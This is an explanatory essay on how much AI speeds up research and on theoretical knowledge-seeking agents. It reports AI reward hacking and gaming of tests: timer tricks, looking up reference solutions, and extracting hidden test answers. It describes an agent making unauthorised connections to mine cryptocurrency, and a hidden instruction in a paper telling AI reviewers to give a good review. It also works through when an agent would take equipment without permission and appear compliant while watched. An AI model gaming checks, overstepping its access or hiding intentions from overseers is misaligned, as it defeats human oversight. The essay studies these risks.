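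Reviewers may miss problems, especially if they hand the reading to a language model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to give a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the graph's colour. The same page reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that about one in 277 published in early 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit can't show how many of the false citations came from AI, but the sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools.

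Real citations can mislead if they leave out where an idea came from. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra in August 2026, it said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

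## How much faster research becomes

When people say that AI speeds up research, they may mean that a single task takes less time, that a whole project finishes sooner, or that a field makes more useful discoveries in a year. The sizes of these gains can differ a great deal. If AI halves the time it takes to write code, and coding takes up a tenth of a project, the project gets only 5% shorter. If researchers use the saved time to write more papers on the same few topics, the field may gain even less.

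### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If that part originally took a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 for planning and analysis and 70 for laboratory work.

| Change | Planning and analysis | Laboratory | Total | Speed-up |
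|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 70 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Planning and analysis ten times as fast | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Planning and analysis instantaneous | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Laboratory time halved | 30 | 35 | 65 | 1.54 |
| Planning and analysis instantaneous, laboratory time halved | 0 | 35 | 35 | 2.86 |

Even an AI that planned and analysed instantly would make this project only 1.43 times as fast. Halving the laboratory time as well would double that to 2.86 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same point about chip design, where speeding up a fifth of the work 20-fold would make the whole process 1.235 times as fast.

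Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work stays the same, and neither is quite true of research. Suppose the 70 laboratory days are ten rounds of a week each. If better proposals settle the question in six rounds, the laboratory work takes 42 days, even if the robots are no faster. Bad proposals, such as Gemini and Maria's incompatible ingredients, lengthen the work. Researchers may also use the time they save to take on more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to Gustafson's law, in which faster machines do more work in the same time. But the paper argues that the gain is in routine problems, because new ones still need human thought.

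### Single tasks

The best controlled evidence comes from programming, which is also a large part of research done on computers. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software and had them list 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

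METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they did not submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

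A reanalysis supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Both estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit.

Other trials found larger gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes three randomised experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by about 26%. Less experienced developers gained more. In a 2026 experiment, 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the typical task, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Misunderstanding the code could matter more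 in research than in ordinary programming, because a scientist who does so may also misunderstand the result.

There is much less controlled evidence on scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports a survey of 251 scientists, who estimated that they worked about twice as fast with ChatGPT and that coding would take about three times as long without it. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers.

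OpenAI ran this study on its own product, and the scientists had chosen to join its free programme. People can also misjudge their own speed, as METR's developers did, so these estimates are weak evidence of the size of the gain. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, is running a randomised experiment that may be a better test. The experiment gives social scientists access to Anthropic's coding agent, and the company has promised to publish the results.

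### Whole projects

Researchers have rarely timed whole projects with and without AI. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists worked with an AI assistant on the kind of assessment that normally summarises a field's evidence for governments. They estimated that a comparable task would have taken 100 to more than 200 person-hours without AI. All of them thought AI had made the work at least twice as fast, but 54% put the speed-up at two to three times and 31% at more than ten times. Judging by the percentages, only 13 people answered. The estimates are rough, since they varied this widely for one joint piece of work. The scientists wrote most of the final report's content themselves, so the assistant's draft was far from finished.

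Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could speed up research, based on 207,000 research sessions. 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) describes how the study divided science into 7,262 tasks and surveyed 528 academics. If fully used, AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%. By Amdahl's law, removing 38% of the hours would make research 1.61 times as fast if the researchers' hours were all that took time. 凤凰网 gives speedups of 2.02 times for statistics and 1.96 times for computer science, consistent with removing about half of the hours. A biologist whose cells need two weeks to grow would save working hours but might not finish much sooner.

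### The pace of AI developers' own research

AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research, most of which runs on computers. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

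Anthropic's own earlier estimates were less than a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the company's document on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from its document on Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right, the company as a whole might not move much faster than METR found. If half of the time needed to improve a model fell to a twelfth and the other half stayed the same, the whole process would be only 1.85 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

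The doubling is also uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warns that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Anthropic also left out of the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

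A rise in benchmark scores measures progress towards a target that Anthropic can test repeatedly by computer. Few other sciences have a target like that, so a similar speed-up elsewhere would be surprising.

### Useful discoveries across a field

Discoveries may grow more slowly than the number of projects. Suppose a field completes 100 projects a year and 20 of them lead to useful discoveries. If AI doubles the number of projects to 200 but only 12% of them lead to useful discoveries, the field makes 24, a gain of 20%.

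AI can increase a researcher's output faster than it increases the usefulness of the work. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz's work with Claude led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. He found that Claude's results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told him that other ecologists would probably find one of the results uninteresting, then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in physics, but in unfamiliar fields he tended to just agree with them.

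Controlled experiments on discoveries are hard to run. A 2024 paper appeared to have done one, and The Decoder reported its main result in *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, but MIT has since disowned the paper.

The largest study of published research, the analysis of 41.3 million papers that Bisht and colleagues cite, is therefore observational. Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its decisions against experts'. Scientists who used AI published more and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with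 similar early careers, but AI users may still have had better data or more money.

To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took random batches of papers and measured how far across the space each batch stretched. The 4.63% narrowing is the difference between the medians for papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The range narrowed in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in follow-on work.

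The study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. Papers using AI were only 0.75% of the total. If they became the majority and still covered fewer topics, the range of topics across science might shrink. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data seemed to explain where AI was used, while a topic's original popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. Researchers can use AI most easily where they have plenty of data, and new topics often have little.

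Most of these papers used older methods, not language models, and the most recent evidence is preliminary. A language model could encourage scientists to enter unfamiliar fields, as Schwartz did, or give thousands of them the same suggestions.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, associating AI use with more novel papers and more citations, although the results depend on how researchers use AI. Papers whose researchers adapted AI to the needs of their field did particularly well at introducing new objects of study. The two findings are compatible, because each paper can contain something new while the papers as a group stay close together. Neither study can show how many discoveries would have happened without AI.

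### Experiments, review, trials and regulation

The steps that AI shortens least will take up a growing share of the time. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. Robots help with some of these problems, but they can't make a tumour respond to a drug sooner. Sisson reports that even at the A-Lab, people still decide what to test next and verify the results.

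More manuscripts also need more reviewers. In 2026, two computer science conferences tried giving authors AI feedback on their papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of authors of theory papers found gaps that took over an hour to fix. Such feedback may save reviewers from some bad submissions, but people still have to decide which results to believe.

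In a much larger experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), about half of 31,020 preprints were randomly assigned to receive comments from a language model in 2024. Sending the comments raised the number of revisions in the following month by about five per 1,000 papers, a 12.55% increase. Many authors may never have opened the comments, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger. But an extra revision doesn't show that a paper got better, or that its authors finished it sooner.

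For a new drug, publication comes early in a much longer process. Companies still have to recruit patients, treat them, wait for the outcome and persuade a regulator. If designing a drug takes one year out of ten, making the design instantaneous would make the whole process only 1.11 times as fast. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many obstacles in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

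AI can also help with the steps that hold research up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that programs could search health records for patients who qualify for a trial, which would make recruitment less laborious. It also proposes that AI systems order experiments from contract research organisations, which already do laboratory and clinical work for others. Faster recruitment would help, but a trial that measures survival after two years would still take at least two years.

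### Whether full autonomy would remove the delays

The argument for full autonomy is that research is delayed even when the machines are ready, because somebody has to read the proposal, approve it and look at the result, perhaps after a weekend. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's scenario with every research task automated, output would rise 16-fold, compared with about twofold at most under partial automation. The 16-fold figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured anything like it for a whole science.

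How much faster research becomes without human review depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose that planning and analysis in the 100-day project were instantaneous, and that people needed five days in total to check and approve the AI's proposals.

| Remaining laboratory or computing time | Total with approval | Total without approval | Extra speed from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 75 days | 70 days | 1.07 times |
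| 35 days | 40 days | 35 days | 1.14 times |
| 7 days | 12 days | 7 days | 1.71 times |
| 1 day | 6 days | 1 day | 6 times |

In slow laboratory work, AI's proposals provide nearly all the gain in speed, but in research that takes a day of computing, waiting for people would become the main delay. This is one reason developers may be tempted to use agents, especially in AI research.

But the table leaves out mistakes. If a one-day check before each of Maria's eight-day rounds prevents more than one wasted round in eight, it saves time on average. People can also avoid approving each experiment separately by approving a whole range in advance, as they did for the robot that searched for better Suzuki–Miyaura conditions.

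The evidence from Anthropic suggests that large gains are possible before full autonomy. METR found that Anthropic's research progressed mainly with AI as an assistant, though The Indian Express reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The evidence is weaker support for the claim that proposals alone would be enough, because Anthropic's assistants also write and run code. To separate the effect of the proposals from the effect of having AI carry them out, someone would have to give similar research teams the same proposals, let an agent carry them out for some teams and people for the others, and compare how long each team took to reach a result that others could reproduce.

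## What a system that wants knowledge for its own sake would do

An agent that runs research by itself needs a goal, and gaining information is an obvious candidate. The agent in Wei and colleagues' account of full discovery maximises information. Theorists began working out how such an agent would behave long before anyone could build one. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

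### Two ways to reward learning

These agents are mathematical ideals that no one could run as programs. Each gives a probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, with simpler worlds getting higher probabilities. After every action, the agent observes something and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, works the same way, but it chooses actions for the reward it expects, while a knowledge-seeking agent gets its score from its own observations.

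Let π be a plan that gives an action for every situation, and let x be everything the agent would observe up to its horizon. P(T) is the current probability of world T, and P(x | π) is the probability of x averaged over all the worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two scores for a plan. In simplified notation, an entropy-seeking agent maximises

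V(π) = −Σ P(x | π) × log₂ P(x | π)

and an information-seeking agent maximises

V(π) = Σ P(T) Σ P(x | T, π) × log₂ [P(x | T, π) / P(x | π)]

The entropy-seeking score counts everything unpredictable in the observations, including noise. The information-seeking score excludes noise because it is the expected information gain defined earlier, applied to everything the agent will do until its horizon.

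Suppose each agent can either roll a fair die or run experiment A from the earlier example. The entropy-seeking agent values each roll at log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and experiment A at only 1 bit, because A has two equally likely results. It will therefore roll the die, and keep rolling it because the die never gets more predictable. The information-seeking agent places no value on the die, so it will run experiment A.

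Orseau said in an interview that his 2011 agent worked only in worlds without randomness, and that elsewhere it might watch television static forever (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by making the agent seek information gain instead.

Simplified versions of both agents behave as the formulas predict. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested them in a simulated maze with a source of noise. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) used a ten-by-ten maze containing a dispenser that gave a reward at random three-quarters of the time. When the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was, they had nothing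 left to learn once they found it. The entropy-seeking agents stayed beside it because it was the only unpredictable thing in the maze, and the information-seeking agent wandered at random. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser, ignored the rewards and discovered more than 90% of the maze.

Theorists have also proved that in any computable world without randomness, both versions come to do as well by their own measure as the best possible plan. Orseau and colleagues showed that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, even in worlds with randomness. AIXI generally learns to predict only the consequences of its own way of behaving, and it may stop exploring too soon.

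No computer could run the exact calculation. Leike and Hutter proved that a program could get arbitrarily close to the best plan if it ran long enough, but nobody could tell when it had run long enough. Practical systems approximate information gain, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says even the approximations take a lot of computation and are hard to extend to video games or robots. So the theorems are better evidence about what this goal leads to than about any existing machine.

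Orseau also pointed out to Muehlhauser that knowledge is hard to fake. A reward-seeking agent could take control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by planting observations for itself, because it already knows what it planted. This is an advantage in a scientist, but it also means the agent has to keep acting on the outside world as long as there is anything left to find out.

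### Exploration and irreversible harm

Some things are dangerous for an agent to test. Most reinforcement learning research avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly.

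They studied reward-seeking agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable world, the agent eventually does about as well as anything could from its position at the time. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it once it does about as well as anything could from inside the pit.

Their theorem assumes that no course of action brings close to the maximum reward forever. It covers any event that someone could, in principle, recognise from the agent's complete record of actions and observations. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

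The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule out a lucky surprise. Suppose it has tried something 50 times without benefit. In some computable world consistent with everything it has observed, the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up after 50 attempts would do badly in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to keep trying everything forever. If each attempt at something has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding the disaster is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

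The event in the theorem could be an irreversible injury to people as well as harm to the agent itself, as long as the injury showed up in the record. The result is about the distant future, though, and gives no date by which the harm must occur. It also allows a harmless outcome, in which the agent loses the ability to cause the event.

Orseau's agent is not covered directly, because it seeks information instead of reward. Two of the covered agents, BayesExp and Inq, do use his method to explore, following an information-seeking plan for a while when they expect to learn enough. But Orseau and colleagues proved that an agent whose only goal is information avoids inescapable traps, because in a trap it sees the same thing whatever it does and has nothing more to learn.

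This caution protects only the agent's future supply of information. If an experiment killed everyone in a city but left the agent's instruments working, the agent would not be in a trap. The only loss it would count is whatever it could still have learned from the city.

An agent can also be too cautious to be asymptotically optimal, and that caution may be the better choice. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or might never give any. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%, and an agent using AIXI's method would stop trying it. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether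 he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor, possibly a person, choose the action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less often. Mentee is therefore only as safe as its mentor, and a mentor can also choose an unfamiliar action without recognising the danger.

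### When a second instrument pays

A small calculation shows when more equipment is worth the effort of getting it. Suppose one instrument yields 0.1 bits a day, and two days' effort obtains a second one just as good. The agent measures nothing during those two days. Over H days, staying with one instrument gives 0.1H bits, and getting the second gives 0.2(H − 2). Getting it pays if

0.2(H − 2) > 0.1H, or H > 4

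An agent with a horizon of one day will never add a second instrument, because the work would take up its whole horizon. An agent with a long horizon should add more than one. If each extra instrument takes two days, k of them give 0.1(1 + k)(H − 2k) bits over a horizon of H days, and the best k is about (H − 2)/4.

| Horizon | One instrument | One extra | Best number of extras | Bits with the best number |
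|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 or 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 days | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 5.6 | 7 | 12.8 |
| 365 days | 36.5 | 72.6 | 91 | 1,683.6 |

With a one-year horizon, the agent would spend its first six months collecting equipment and would hardly look like a scientist to someone watching. Discounting later information has the same effect as a short horizon. If each day's information counts for a fixed fraction of the previous day's, getting the second instrument is worthwhile only when that fraction is above about 0.71.

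So far, the agent could be obtaining an instrument by filling in a request form. Suppose that takes ten days, while taking one without permission takes two. If the agent's horizon is between 4 and 20 days, it learns more with the instrument only if it takes it without permission. With a longer horizon, it gains either way, but taking the instrument gives 1.6 bits more, and the score ignores permission. Now suppose the agent might be caught and shut down before it learned anything. With a 30-day horizon, it would still take the instrument if the risk was below about 29%. With a 365-day horizon, the limit is about 2%, because a shutdown would cut off more future learning. An agent with a long horizon might therefore request instruments for as long as people were watching closely.

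The calculation assumes that there is always more to learn and that every instrument yields information at the same rate. If only 1 bit remains to be learned, two instruments still yield 0.6 bits over five days, compared with 0.5 from one. Over ten days or more, one instrument can collect the whole bit, so adding a second only makes this happen sooner. If no more than 0.4 bits remain, the second instrument never increases the total.

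An agent with a narrow question may well run out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues note that if an agent's starting uncertainty is finite, so is the total information it can expect to gain. An agent that only had to settle whether OTS167 acts through MELK would soon have no use for more sequencing machines. If it were asked to learn about the universe instead, it wouldn't run out of things to learn in any period that matters to people. The resources an agent would want to acquire therefore depend on the scope of the question and the horizon.

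### Instrumental goals and the power-seeking theorems

The same reasoning applies to goals other than knowledge. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help achieve almost any goal. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument into his instrumental convergence thesis.

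Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the thesis combines claims that need separate support. Power may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without trying to disempower humanity. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues from the usefulness of power to catastrophe must also show that an AI would care too little about anything else.

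Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with actions leading from one to another and a reward for each state. Roughly, a state gives an agent more power if the agent could do well from there under a wider range of possible rewards.

Suppose an agent cares only about which of ten possible final states it ends up in. One is being shut down, and the agent can reach any of the other nine by staying on. For any ten different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in a tenth of the possible ways to assign them to the states, so staying on is the best choice in the other nine-tenths. Under the general theorems, when one action leaves more options open than another, in a precise sense, the best plan for most ways of assigning the rewards is to keep the options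 open.

The result holds only under strict conditions. The agent must know how its actions change the world and plan perfectly. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping rewards between them makes sense. Because the result is about final states, the agent must also value the distant future almost as much as the present. Later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of perfect planning.

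The main criticism is that "most" counts every assignment of rewards equally, while developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Training might produce either the common goals or the rare ones for which shutdown is acceptable, and we can't tell which from the theorem. Thorstad adds that this kind of theorem doesn't establish the catastrophic version of the claim, since keeping options open is far less extreme than taking control of humanity.

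The theorems also apply poorly to an agent that seeks knowledge, because they assume the agent already knows how the world works. Such an agent would have little left to learn. The two-instrument calculation is a more direct argument, but it shows that more equipment is useful only under its own assumptions.

Thorstad's bank example is less reassuring about Orseau's agent than about most others. A person's scruples compete with the wish for money, but nothing competes with the agent's single goal. The agent is therefore likely to pursue whatever is useful to that goal whenever the expected gain in information exceeds the expected loss.

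Thorstad discusses an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems won't interpret instructions so crudely. GPT-4o's answer is some evidence about language models, which learn from people's writing about right and wrong, though an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it controlled laboratories. The answer is no evidence about an agent that understands people's objections but has no reason to act on them.

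### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building an AI that is as curious as possible and tries to understand the universe. He argued that curiosity would make the AI safer because it would favour humanity's survival, as a universe with people is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

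Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. He argued that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, so trying to make a curious AI might produce an AI with a different goal. He also thought curiosity would be a bad goal even if the attempt worked. An AI that found people interesting could dissect some of them and study the rest in simulations. It might also learn what it wanted to know about flourishing people and move on. Alexander compared this to scientists who built comfortable colonies of rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments that were much worse for the rats.

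Musk was still making the argument in November 2025, when he said in a podcast with the investor Nikhil Kamath that an AI should care about truth and beauty as well as curiosity. This makes the proposal less dependent on curiosity, but it doesn't explain why an AI that valued all three would leave people free or well.

Orseau's agents allow a more exact test of the argument because they define what "interesting" means. If it means unpredictable, people have no special protection, since a television showing static is also unpredictable and takes much less energy to run. Musk is partly right if it means informative. Human societies contain a great deal that an AI couldn't work out from rocks, and killing everyone would destroy evidence that can't be replaced. An information-seeking agent with a long horizon would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it had studied them.

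The agent might not need many people. If it wants to know an average, such as how quickly people react to a sound, each doubling of the number of people it measures adds about half a bit of information. Measuring eight billion people instead of eight million would add only about 5 bits. The agent would lose more by having fewer people if it wanted to know the details of each person's life, but it might be able to record those details, and people's random behaviour would add nothing to its knowledge.

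Leaving people alone may also be a slow way to learn about them. Medical researchers randomly assign treatments because, when patients choose for themselves, researchers often can't separate a drug's effect from the reasons people took it. Ethics committees stop researchers from randomly assigning injuries, but an agent scored only on information has no reason to avoid such experiments if they would teach it more. If watching a society yielded 0.1 bits a day and interfering with it yielded 0.5, the agent would interfere, unless the damage reduced what it could learn later by more than it gained.

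A better defence of Musk's conclusion is that people would use very little of the resources available to a powerful AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion from before xAI's launch, one commenter guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. If that guess is right, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could save them. An information-seeking agent probably wouldn't kill people just to use their atoms, because it would learn more from living people than a billionth of what it could learn elsewhere.

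But the same commenter thinks that an AI takeover is about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths. One reason is that developing the Earth as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping it livable might delay the AI by about a month. An agent that seeks information would have to compare what it could learn from living people with what it could learn from an extra month of growth. Nobody knows which would be greater, and the answer could change as the agent learned more about people. Sparing people might delay the agent only slightly, but that doesn't address Alexander's worry about experiments, because an agent that experiments on people has good reason to keep them alive.

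Alexander's case has weak points too. His claim that nobody can reliably give an AI a chosen goal counts against every plan to do so, including plans to make an AI care about people. His comparison with rats assumes that the AI would eventually run out of things to learn from a free society, but a society that keeps changing might stay informative for a very long time. These points make a curious AI more likely to keep some people alive, but they don't make it likely to treat them well, because an agent that maximises information values a happy life and a miserable one equally if it learns the same amount from each.

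## How a system without that goal can come to seek knowledge or resources

Orseau's agents seek information because a formula makes that their goal. Real research systems have ordinary tasks, such as making a program run faster, but some have sought information or computing power that nobody meant them to have. This behavior can start in at least four ways. Training can reward it, a model can copy it from people, a scaffold can produce it over many steps, and developers can accidentally select for it when they choose between predictors. The evidence is strongest for training by reward and weakest for the choice between predictors.

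### Rewards for research results

Sometimes a reinforcement learning agent is scored on a research result, such as a faster program or a lower error on test data. The agent can then raise its score by doing better research or by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Reward hacking often starts with finding out how the scoring works.

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts begin by looking for information about the scorer. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%. In one simple form of training, developers keep the successful attempts and train the agent to imitate them. Each round then triples the odds that an attempt begins with the scorer:

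odds after n rounds = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

After four rounds, 45% of attempts begin with a look at the scorer, and after six rounds, 88% do. The developers never rewarded curiosity about the scorer as such. If looking at the scorer wasted time and cut the success rate to 15%, the same training would make it rarer.

What the agent learns also depends on how varied the tasks are. If every task has the same flaw, the agent may learn only to exploit that flaw. If the flaws differ, or developers keep fixing them, the habit that works across tasks is to investigate each new test, which makes seeking knowledge a means to a higher score. The agent could also develop a habit of taking extra computing power wherever that raises its score.

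Developers have seen such habits form during training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model to write faster code for graphics processors, with rewards based on measured running time. Some of the model's programs moved work to where the timer didn't record it, and others stored earlier results and reused them. According to the paper, developers can't anticipate such tricks and discover them only during training. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents learning to solve programming tasks looked up the reference solution instead, until the developers cut off their access to it. Both cases are clear examples of reward hacking but weaker evidence of resource-seeking, because the systems acquired nothing they could use beyond the task.

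By June 2026, cheating had made a leading model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

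METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation.

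So in automated research, a high score can come from a good method or from knowledge of the test. A laboratory that rewards an agent for its scores may be training it to acquire that knowledge.

### Processors used to mine cryptocurrency

The clearest reported case of an agent taking resources during training comes from *Let It Flow* (2025). The paper describes ROME, a model trained to write software and carry out tasks with computer tools. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the warnings recurred at irregular times, and when the team compared them with the training records, they matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

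The agent made unauthorised network connections and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt included a request for mining, and no task required it.

The paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but that explanation is incomplete. Mining would be instrumental if the coins helped the agent do something else, and nothing in the paper suggests that the agent spent them or scored higher because of them. If mining earned no reward, reinforcement learning would not have directly strengthened it.

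The habit could have come from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, ROME learned from about a million code repositories and from records of stronger models using tools, and this material may have included mining software. Running the same tasks on copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations.

Whatever the cause, the case shows that an agent can divert computing power without being told to. Developers may find out from something other than their training measurements, as they did here from a firewall warning.

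### Copying people who wanted more

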